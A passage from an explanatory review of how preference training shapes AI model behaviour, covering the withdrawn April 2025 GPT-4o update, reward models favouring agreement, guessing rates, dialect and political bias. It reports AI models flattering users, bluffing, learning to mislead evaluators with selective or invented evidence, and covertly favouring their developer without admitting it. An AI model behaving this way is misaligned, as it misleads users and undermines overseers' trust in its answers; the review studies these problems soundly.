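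- *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) found that language learners did not reliably adopt more words from an AI partner than from a human one, after allowing for how many new words each partner used.

Written text is weak evidence of people's own habits, because someone may have pasted in a model's answer. But if the next model learns from an answer on Stack Exchange, it makes little difference whether a person or a model wrote it.

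Adopting a few fashionable words is also very different from changing one's values. *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that a change in how often people use a word is not in itself a change in its meaning. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) notes that the podcast results don't establish that people are starting to sound alike, because that claim would require evidence that they use fewer alternatives.

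The evidence is weakest on whether exposure to a chatbot's style changes how people rate it. Participants in the picture game later chose the chatbot's word as their preferred label 63% of the time, which suggests that exposure can change preferences as well as speech. None of these studies measured whether people rate a chatbot's style more highly after using it for months. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that when users select all the training data from a model's own outputs and gradually come to like what they see, whichever option has an early lead eventually takes over. Enough outside data prevents this. The fall in the use of "delve" suggests another limit, since people can tire of a habit once they recognise it.

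### Created by preferences or inherited from examples?

Google DeepMind's results could be read as favourable to preference training, because the later stages can't have added much bias of the kinds tested if a model with only SFT behaves like the finished one. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about opinions. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on public datasets and tracked the models' stances on subjects such as immigration.

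Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed these stances quickly. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of model-written examples, hardly changed its neutrality but raised its support for immigration by 15 points. Both shifts matched the training data, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

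Bhatia and colleagues report that preference training on two popular datasets then changed little, because the winning and losing answers usually took similar stances. Their figures are less clear-cut, since support on climate change rose by 20 points under PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and by 27 under SimPO, a relative of DPO. Those changes are comparable to some of those from SFT.

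They also built a dataset in which the winning answer always supported a position and the losing one opposed it. DPO then shifted the Llama model by 53 points towards supporting immigration. PPO hardly moved it, probably because of the drift penalty. Weakening the penalty allowed more change. This is roughly what the odds formula predicts.

But even if preference training adds little to the current model, it may have shaped the models that wrote its training examples. WildChat's neutral answers came from GPT-3.5, which had also gone through preference training. If that training made GPT-3.5 cautious, the Llama model picked up a preference-trained habit through SFT alone. Google DeepMind makes a related point in favour of the method, which is that a behaviour is easier to pass on once a teacher model has learned it through reinforcement learning.

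Critics may therefore be right that a reward caused the trait, even if the model acquired it at a different stage, by imitating another model's answers. They may also be wrong about both the cause and the stage, if the trait was already in the pretraining text or the first human examples. To find out, a developer could train two teacher models from the same starting model, one with the suspect reward and one without it, and then train a new student model on each teacher's answers to the same prompts. If only the first teacher's student had the trait, the reward would have created it and imitation would have preserved it. None of these studies included this test.

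## Agreement, flattery and unearned confidence

Sycophancy and unearned confidence are the two harmful traits with the strongest evidence linking them to preference training. In the best-documented case of sycophancy, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 that flattered ChatGPT's users, and withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

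OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

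An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores sycophantic answers 0.5 points below other answers, users' thumbs ratings score them 0.6 points above, and a tenth of the starting model's answers are sycophantic. If the primary reward has all the weight, the odds formula with β = 8 gives a sycophancy rate of 0.2% after training. Splitting the weight equally reduces the primary reward's penalty to 0.25 points and adds 0.3 points from the thumbs ratings. Sycophantic answers then have a 0.05-point advantage, and their rate after training is 14%.

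OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't reveal the problem. The new version generally did well on fixed sets of test prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so a model trained to earn a thumbs-up was likely to do well. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy.

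OpenAI has experienced staff spend time talking to each new model, and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. They did not mention sycophancy by name, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company had to decide whether to hold back a model with good metrics because of these impressions, and it chose to launch.

By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the update had been a mistake. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the mistake on paying too much attention to short-term feedback.

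The withdrawal shows that OpenAI did not want the trait, even if users in the trial liked the model. It is harder to check whether the thumbs ratings favoured sycophancy and how far training increased it. OpenAI says that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers, but it does not say by how much, or how often the model was sycophantic before and after the update. It also does not report a control run without the thumbs reward.

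### The reward gap between agreeing and correcting

Some of those measurements exist for open models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies prompts in which the user holds a false belief. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) One user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. Muscle can't turn into fat, so a good answer has to correct the user.

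For each prompt of this kind, they define a mean reward gap:

gap = average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers

Both averages are over answers the starting model might give. The gap is therefore the reward advantage of agreement in cases where agreeing is a mistake. If the gap is positive, the covariance identity implies that agreement will become more common as training begins.

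Judges create this gap only through mixed comparisons, where one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects her. When both answers agree, a judge's choice shows which one is better, perhaps because it is better written, but not whether agreement is better than correction. A developer could collect a million comparisons and still have few that bear on sycophancy. This result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can score every answer independently. A real reward model has to extrapolate, so a judge who picks the warmer of two agreeing answers may also raise the scores of warm, agreeing answers in general.

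If the Bradley-Terry model fits the judges' choices, the gap equals the average log odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. An average of log odds can differ from a simple count of wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat any correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so dangerous that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed comparisons, but the gap is negative:

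0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) ≈ −0.09

Training would still make this model more sycophantic. The dangerous answers would soon disappear, while the other agreeing answers would keep their lead of 0.41 points. If half of all answers agreed with the user at the start, about 82% would agree at β = 4. Shapira and colleagues point out that the mean gap reliably predicts the direction of change only under weak optimisation pressure, and that under strong pressure the highest-scoring answers in each group matter most.

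To see how often the gap is positive, the researchers took factual questions from standard tests and either added a user's mistaken suggestion or had the user challenge a first answer with "Are you sure?" They collected 128 answers to each prompt, telling the model to support the user's view in half of them and to put accuracy first in the rest. Three open reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

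The average reward favoured agreement on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, with similar results for all three reward models. This happened slightly more often with challenges to a first answer than with suggestions. The reward favoured correction on most prompts, so training on it should make a model more accurate there, but this is little help to users whose misconceptions fall in the other group.

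The researchers tested this prediction by having another model write several answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. This applies optimisation pressure without any training, and the pressure grows with the number of answers. As that number rose, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap. The researchers also compared one open model before and after reinforcement learning and found it more sycophantic afterwards. This comparison directly tests whether sycophancy increases during training, but it involves only one pair of models.

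Agreement may not explain the whole gap. The model was instructed to support the user and not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, so the agreeing answers probably also sounded more confident. Shapira and colleagues concede that the reward models may have rewarded this confident style. The three reward models are also small, and commercial developers often use much larger ones.

Judges might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect the second cause is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, and conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than using separate judges. Nobody has tested the conjecture on ChatGPT, but its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons use the same arrangement, since users rate the answers to their own prompts.

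Their proposed correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = r − λ · A

A is 1 for such an answer and 0 for any other. The penalty λ is just large enough to keep agreement from rising above its rate in the starting model:

λ = (1/β) · log( average of exp(βr) over agreeing answers / average of exp(βr) over correcting answers )

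If this is negative, no penalty is needed. In the example with the dangerous answers, λ is 0.38 at β = 4. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that don't increase agreement, the resulting one is closest to what training would otherwise have produced. It should therefore lose as little as possible of what else the model learned from the reward.

This correction only prevents preference training from increasing sycophancy, so it would not remove sycophancy that a model already had. It also requires a way to tell which of the user's beliefs are false and a program that can recognise when the model agrees with them. Agreement is difficult to recognise when a model agrees by choosing what to leave out, and a policy trained hard against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty but did not train a model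 with it.

### What sycophantic answers do to users

When people ask a chatbot about their own conduct, its mistakes are harder to catch than factual ones because there is usually no answer to look up. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared how 11 AI models and people respond to such questions.

On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The article describes the models' rate as 48% higher, which means 48 percentage points, since a chart that The Decoder reproduces gives the differences in points, from 38 for the least sycophantic model to 55 for the most. The models' average was therefore about 87%, more than twice the human rate.

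These percentages count only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action, which for the typical model was 885 of 3,027. The rest may have been more balanced or implicitly agreed with the user by offering help without questioning the plan.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models took the writer's side 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a third set of statements, which described harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models tested included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family. Developers have since released several newer generations, so these figures may not apply to the models of late 2026.

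Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments to find out whether such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where most people had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Some participants got a sycophantic reply and others got a non-sycophantic one.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
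|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare the average ratings of the two groups. Part of the difference may therefore come from the other replies, which sided with the majority in the imagined dilemmas and could have made people more apologetic. The effects were smallest in the most realistic setting, where people discussed their own conflicts. Participants reported only their intentions, and the experiments did not check whether anyone apologised.

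Even so, participants preferred the sycophantic replies. In an earlier version of the article, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated them about 9% higher in quality in both the first imagined dilemma and the live chat. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

The researchers' explanation is that people enjoy seeing themselves as decent and honourable, and a sycophantic answer lets them do so without changing anything. The sycophantic chatbot also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and was less likely to bring up that person's point of view, which may keep users from noticing when that view is missing.

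Each participant saw and rated only one kind of chatbot, much as a ChatGPT user gives a thumbs up or down to a single answer. The results are therefore good evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can reward sycophancy, but weaker evidence about side-by-side comparisons, where a judge might notice that only one answer considers the other person.

### Why a guess can score better than an honest answer

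Suppose a user asks when a little-known bridge opened. The model's best guess is 1874, with a 20% chance of being right. It can state that date as a fact, or say that it doesn't know. A judge who has no time to check will probably choose the date, because only that answer appears to solve the user's problem.

A test with an answer key can also reward unearned confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the popular tests of AI models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can therefore score higher than "I don't know", but never lower. They compare the model to a student who fills in every blank on an exam.

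Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model the size of the penalty. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is greater than t. The table shows the average score for a guess. "I don't know" scores 0 in every column.

| Chance of being right | Mistakes cost nothing | Mistakes cost 1 point (t = 50%) | Mistakes cost 3 points (t = 75%) |
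|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

Kalai and colleagues want the penalties added to the tests that developers already compete on. They argue that a separate honesty test would do little good while all the other tests still rewarded guessing.

This problem also arises outside preference training. A checkable reward that gives either full credit or none, like NVIDIA's for programming, scores a hopeless attempt at least as highly as an admission of failure. Kalai and colleagues show that even pretraining alone should produce errors about facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If a fifth of such facts appear only once in the training text, a pretrained model will probably get at least about a fifth of them wrong. Later training affects whether the model states these errors confidently or expresses uncertainty.

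Like Fein and colleagues' tests of reward models, other experiments suggest that preference training pushes models towards confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues added stated confidence levels to answers and found that reward models tended to score answers higher when the stated confidence was high, regardless of the answers' quality. They also found that models tended to overstate their confidence after RLHF. Human judges may be partly responsible. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that the human comparisons developers use for preference training were biased against answers that express uncertainty.

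A judge is sometimes right to reject a hedged answer, such as "It may possibly be the case that Paris is the capital of France." The reward becomes harmful when it penalises hedging equally whether or not the model has reason to be unsure. An experiment can detect this only if it varies confidence and correctness separately.

Judges who can't recognise a wrong answer can also train a model to make its mistakes more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used a standard form of RLHF to train models to answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct.

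After the training, the models convinced these evaluators more often but did not get more answers right. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for the reading questions and 18% for the programs. Although nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, they had learned to support wrong answers to the reading questions with selective or invented evidence.

The models in that experiment were small and are now outdated, and today's developers can check many programs automatically. But the experiment remains the clearest demonstration that optimising for human approval can increase approval without increasing accuracy. Its time limit also matters, because paid raters rarely have an hour for each answer, and a ChatGPT user may click thumbs up or down after a few seconds.

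### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, measures how often they guess when they should admit ignorance. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the test with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. It calculates what the firm calls the hallucination rate:

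rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes questions that the model answers correctly, so a rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the remaining questions, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

The rates below for OpenAI's models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Those for Claude and for both Gemini models at high effort come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

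| Model | Effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

To work out how often a model is wrong, a user needs its accuracy as well as its guessing rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the test, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At maximum effort it answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must answer about 12% wrongly. That is about 57% of the 21% it doesn't get right, a guessing rate almost as high as Astra's. A model with a guessing rate of 4% that got half of the questions right would answer only 2% of them wrongly, but it would leave the other 48% unanswered or only partly answered.

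The ideal guessing rate is above zero. Suppose a model is certain of 700 answers in 1,000, has a 60% chance of being right on another 100 and has almost no idea about the last 200. Attempting the 100 raises its expected net score, because a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses. If it gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and declines the last 200, it has guessed wrongly on 40 of the 240 questions it didn't get right, which is a guessing rate of 17%. A rate of 59% is much harder to explain in this way.

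The rates can't show that OpenAI's preference training rewards bluffing while Google's does not. The companies use different pretraining data, example answers and tests, and any of these could affect when a model learns to decline. Checkable rewards could too, depending on how they score "I don't know". The rate also covers only the questions that each model failed to answer correctly, so more accurate models are measured on a different set of questions.

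Gemini 4 Carbon's guessing rate was nearly three times as high at high effort as at medium, so a change in settings can alter the rate without any new training. Perhaps the model is more likely to produce a reason to answer when it reasons for longer. This difference is a good reason for caution with the table, which compares most models at their highest settings. Those settings may not be equivalent across companies.

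Changes between generations are just as hard to attribute. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. This shows how much a developer can reduce guessing, but not which change reduced it. The 51% comes from the older set of questions, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't prove that guessing has since increased.

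To identify preference training as the cause, a developer would have to run the test with the same questions and settings on versions of one model saved before and after that stage. It would also have to check whether preference training rewarded wrong guesses more than honest refusals. Artificial Analysis can't do either because it has access only to finished models.

### When users want agreement and confidence

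People want some agreement and confidence from a chatbot. Someone who is right wants to be told so, and someone grieving may want sympathy more than a balanced assessment. A chatbot that disputed every opinion and qualified every fact would be exhausting. After the GPT-4o incident, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI similarly noted that no single default could suit them all.

The harmful trait is agreement that doesn't depend on whether the user is right. A developer can measure it by asking the same question twice, once with a correct suggestion from the user and once with a wrong one. A good model agrees only with the correct suggestion. Penalising every agreement would train a model to be contrary, so Shapira and colleagues apply their penalty only where the user's belief is false.

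The same distinction applies to confidence. If about 90% of the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right, its confidence is useful, however bold it sounds. A user who dislikes "I don't know" can still ask for a best guess, and the model can give one, labelled as a guess.

This is harder to apply to personal advice, where reasonable people disagree about what the user should have done. Cheng and colleagues took their human answers from highly rated Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, and note that these probably reflect American norms. They don't claim that a model should endorse people's actions exactly 39% of the time, and their evidence doesn't rest only on that figure. When a model sides with half of the people a forum judged to be in the wrong, different norms are unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

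Their experiments also separate warmth from sycophancy. In the first imagined dilemma, some replies were friendly and others machine-like. The tone did not significantly affect how far participants thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends, but the content of the advice did. A developer could therefore keep the warmth that users enjoy and still have the model tell them when they owe someone an apology.

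Users' approval doesn't establish that an answer was good, because they give it without knowing what the answer left out. The participants in the imagined dilemmas rated the advice without being told that most people had judged them to be in the wrong. Similarly, when a user who wants to know the date a bridge opened clicks thumbs-up on a confident answer, the click shows only that she thought the date was right.

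OpenAI responded to users' differing tastes by promising a choice of personalities, so that people who want more encouragement can have it. But rewarding a supportive personality could make the others more agreeable too, much as mentions of goblins spread beyond the Nerdy prompt.

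## Social, political and commercial biases

Few studies of social, political and commercial biases trace a bias from a reward to a model's behaviour. Others show only that a finished model has the bias, that a reward model favours it, or that it changed during training.

### Race and dialect

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken mainly by Black Americans. Researchers can test a model for prejudice against AAE speakers by giving it the same message in AAE and in standard American English, then comparing what it predicts about the speaker. This is called a matched-guise test, after experiments in which people judged recordings of one text in two accents. The test can reveal covert bias, which appears even when nobody mentions race.

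Earlier tests of finished models had found the strongest covert bias in those with preference training, but that doesn't show that the training caused it. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, therefore tested Llama 3 8B before and after preference training. They put each message into a sentence such as 'He says "…". He is' and recorded how probable the model found words such as "brilliant" as the next word. For messages with the same meaning in both dialects, a word's association score is:

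score = average of log( P(word after the AAE message) / P(word after the standard message) )

A score of 0.7 means that the word is typically about twice as probable after African American English (AAE) as after standard English. Before preference training, the model associated both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with AAE, and neutral ones with standard English. When the messages in the two dialects differed in meaning, it also associated less prestigious jobs with AAE, though the topics of the messages may partly explain that.

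The researchers tried DPO and ORPO, which need no reward model, and RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses one. None of these training methods changed the covert pattern much, and neither did longer training, other preference datasets or translating the comparisons into AAE. Biases that appeared when the prompt named a racial group changed more easily.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before DPO made the covert associations even harder to change. In the test with matched meanings, DPO shifted the trait scores by an average of 0.175 without prior SFT and 0.053 with it. The standard deviation of these shifts, which was 0.031 without SFT and 0.005 with it, matters more because a uniform shift would leave the traits in the same order. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that SFT "calcifies" a model's biases, which is a concern because developers normally do SFT first. But the comparison doesn't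 show whether SFT makes biases in particular harder to change or has the same effect on all of a model's behaviour.

The original bias came from pretraining, since the model had it before any later training. It probably persisted through preference training because few of the comparisons concerned how a model judges speakers of African American English (AAE).

Reward models have problems with African American English (AAE) too. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used rule-based programs to translate 1,843 test comparisons into AAE and tested 17 reward models on both versions. Accuracy was four percentage points lower on average for the AAE versions, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher in standard English, but in AAE it gave the higher score to an answer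 that gave the PIN as "1234".

All 17 reward models also scored answers in standard English higher than their AAE translations, by about 0.4 to 1.0 standard deviations, even when the question was in AAE. Clumsy translation may explain some of this gap, since AAE speakers had rated the output of one of the translation programs only moderately natural. On 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions, six models favoured standard English, nine favoured AAE and two showed no clear preference. But these texts were mostly social media posts without a prompt, unlike the answers that reward models normally score.

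*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested ten reward models by pairing the same correct answer with a question written in standard English and in African American English (AAE). Eight scored the answer differently depending on the question's dialect. On average, the standard English version led to higher scores on algorithm tasks, and the AAE version on logic and planning tasks. All these differences were small. They also affect training less than they might seem to, because lowering the score of every answer to an AAE question by the same amount doesn't change which answer scores highest.

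The evidence is clearer that finished models serve speakers of African American English (AAE) less well. Elle found lower accuracy on reasoning questions in AAE in every model family tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In nine smaller open models, accuracy was about three percentage points lower. A gap already appears after pretraining, when models gave a typical token of the AAE questions about 57% of the probability they gave a typical token of the standard versions. Elle did not train any models, so these measurements can't show how much later training stages add to the gap.

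### Agreement with stereotypes

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured several kinds of behaviour in four small models before and after training. They trained Llama 7B and three models from the open Pythia family on about 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons between answers, first using SFT to imitate the preferred answers, then using either PPO or DPO.

To measure stereotypes, the researchers asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 prejudiced statements about 24 demographic groups.

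| Measure | Before training | After PPO or DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with stereotypes | Under 40% | Over 80% |
| Failure to recognise immoral acts | 56.8% | 38.3% (PPO), 40.3% (DPO) |
| Toxic language | Similar | Similar |
| Accuracy on a truthfulness test | Higher | 25% lower on average |
| Leaks of private information | Lower | 12% higher on average |

Training improved the models' moral judgements but doubled their agreement with stereotypes. A model that had simply learned to say "yes" more often would show both changes, because saying "yes" to a stereotype counted against it, and "yes" was always the correct answer when it was asked whether an act was immoral.

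Li and colleagues suspect something similar, at least for the stereotypes, suggesting that training on helpful answers makes a model more inclined to agree with whatever the user says. Asking the models whether they also agree with the opposite of each stereotype would help to test this. If they agreed with both, the problem would be sycophancy more than prejudice, though users might not notice the difference.

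Most of the increase in agreement with stereotypes came during SFT, before PPO or DPO began. The preference data may still have contributed, because the SFT examples were the answers that had won the comparisons. For example, 5.7% of the winning answers were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the losing ones, and training the models to imitate the winners slightly increased their toxicity. PPO or DPO, which also learn from the losing answers, then reduced it. Li and colleagues did not measure whether a reward model gave higher scores to answers that agreed with stereotypes, and the models they tested are several generations old.

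### Political slant

Some reward models favour left-leaning statements. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. Three open reward models trained on general human preferences gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores.

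The researchers then trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets, including scientific questions and everyday facts, and removed the little political content they found. The models still favoured the left in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size. The lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but both kinds of reward model favoured the right on taxes.

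The cause is unknown. Wording that happened to correlate with both falsehood and right-wing views might explain the result for one dataset, but not for the other three. The reward models may also have learned from their pretraining text which political views tend to accompany accurate statements. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit other values from pretraining. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites Ceron and colleagues' finding that most of the political content in the pretraining and post-training data they examined leaned left.

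Tests of finished models also tend to find that they lean left. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which uses role-play, seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). xAI's Grok had no statistically significant lean.

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, objects that many such tests force a model to agree or disagree with a statement. A model that would normally explain both sides has to pick one, so the test may create the lean it measures. Tam instead gave Llama 3.1 8B 84 unfinished sentences to complete, many of them political. Before SFT and preference training, the model took sides, though not always the same one. It wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people" and that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". After training, it described the policy or listed arguments on both sides.

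Tam also measured each prompt's position along a direction in the model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. The range of positions shrank by more than three quarters after training. Tam found the direction in the trained model, so the measurements are less reliable for the original, but the model's answers also became less partisan. The trained model's internal activity still distinguishes between the parties, and artificially strengthening that signal can make its answers partisan again.

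Forced choices can't explain all of the lean, however. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, showed 7,434 Americans open-ended answers to questions about 20 disputed issues, such as gun control. On average, default answers from GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick won more approval from the liberal side than from the conservative side, but Grok 4.1's did not. A general dislike of AI answers among conservatives probably doesn't explain this gap, because when GPT 5.4 was instructed to give each side a short paragraph, the average difference in approval was below five percentage points.

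Preference training's contribution is less clear. Bhatia and colleagues' experiments suggest that much depends on whether the preferred answers consistently take one side. Tam's comparison covers SFT and DPO together, so we can't tell from it which of them made Llama's answers more balanced. A model can also become less partisan in tone and still choose arguments that one side likes better.

The same difficulty arises with bias towards a country. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) described conflicts between pairs of countries to seven open models and asked which side had acted more justifiably. They compared each model's answers before and after post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Six models moved towards their developer's side. The three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. Alibaba's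 Qwen 2.5 changed most, with its odds of siding with China rising from about 0.9:1 to about 18:1.

Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly favouring China. With only seven models, a split of six to one or wider would occur by chance about one time in eight. Despite the title, the comparison doesn't show that human judges were responsible, because post-training includes SFT, often on answers written by other models. The experiment with Qwen's censored answers showed that imitation alone can pass on a political habit.

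### What would count as neutral

A measurement of slant depends on where the researcher places the middle. One baseline is the zero point of a political questionnaire, which depends on the questions included. Another is public opinion, but matching it would make a model's politics change with every election. Stray and colleagues point out that researchers who use these baselines don't argue that either is neutral.

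*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) places answers on a scale from 1 to 5 between a left-wing and a right-wing example, with 3 as balanced. A more extreme right-wing example could make the same answer appear further to the left. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that developers can only approximate neutrality, for example by having a model decline to answer, present several reasonable views or be open about its bias.

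Stray and colleagues propose a standard that doesn't require a political midpoint. They first discard any answer that another answer beats with one side without losing approval on the other. Of those left, the most neutral is the one with the smallest difference in approval between the sides. Suppose three answers get these ratings:

| Answer | Approval among supporters of a policy | Approval among opponents |
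|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% |
| B | 65% | 62% |
| C | 50% | 50% |

The rule excludes C, even though it is perfectly even, because both sides prefer B. B is more neutral than A because its difference is 3 points rather than 40. This rule prevents a model from achieving neutrality by being equally useless to everyone.

In the experiment, answers with a paragraph for each side were most often the most neutral. People approved of them less than of answers that argued only for their own side, but by less than ten percentage points on average. A developer could therefore make a model more balanced without losing much approval.

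Equal approval works less well when the dispute is about facts, because a group that believes something false may disapprove of any accurate answer. Stray and colleagues therefore chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. The method also requires choosing which groups to balance. The experiment divided Americans into two sides on each issue, but the method can handle more groups or give larger ones more weight.

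### Whose preferences a reward counts

Ordinary preference training isn't designed to balance the preferences of different groups. Suppose 70% of judges always prefer one answer and 30% always prefer another. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the majority's answer scores 0.85 points higher. If the policy starts by giving each answer half the time, then after training at β = 4 it gives the majority's answer 97% of the time and the minority's only 3%.

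A reward model would learn the same preference whether 70% of judges always picked the first answer or every judge was undecided and picked it 70% of the time. Unless the data records who made each choice, these two cases look the same. The data also doesn't normally record how strongly judges feel, so each judge counts once even if the majority barely cares and the minority finds the answer insulting.

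An average can hide the same problem in a developer's tests. Suppose 80% of the majority and 30% of the minority approve of one answer, while 60% of each group approves of another. With the same 70:30 split, the first answer has the higher overall approval, 65% against 60%, even though most of the minority does not approve of it.

It also matters who judges the responses. Mire and colleagues note that developers disclose little about the judges behind most preference datasets, and found that the datasets contain little African American English (AAE). Including more AAE speakers would help, but developers would also need to account for variation in their preferences rather than rely on a single average. In one study the paper cites, AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less desirable than one that used standard English. Assuming that every AAE speaker wants replies in the same dialect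 would therefore be another mistake.

### Favouring the company that made the model

A user who asks for a forecast expects the model's best estimate, whatever she plans to do with it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested this with prompts in which a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years and mentioned a possible investment in one of six AI companies. Claude models gave lower probabilities of a burst when the company was Anthropic, their developer. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less favourable when the user mentioned Google. Qureshi (2026), who discusses the research with co-author Owain Evans, notes that Claude did not lower its estimates for Google or OpenAI.

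Betley and colleagues use "value leakage" for cases where a model's values influence an answer against the user's wishes. They infer those values from the model's stated preferences or its behaviour. The leakage is covert if someone who believed what the model said would think the answer unbiased. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest in its reasoning about the bubble, but rarely admitted that this had changed its estimate.

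A second test makes it less likely that the investment merely led Claude to answer a different question, about Anthropic's prospects. The user quoted a post that criticised language models and happened to tag an AI company, then asked whether *any* company would reach human-level AI with such models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave more favourable answers when the post tagged Anthropic.

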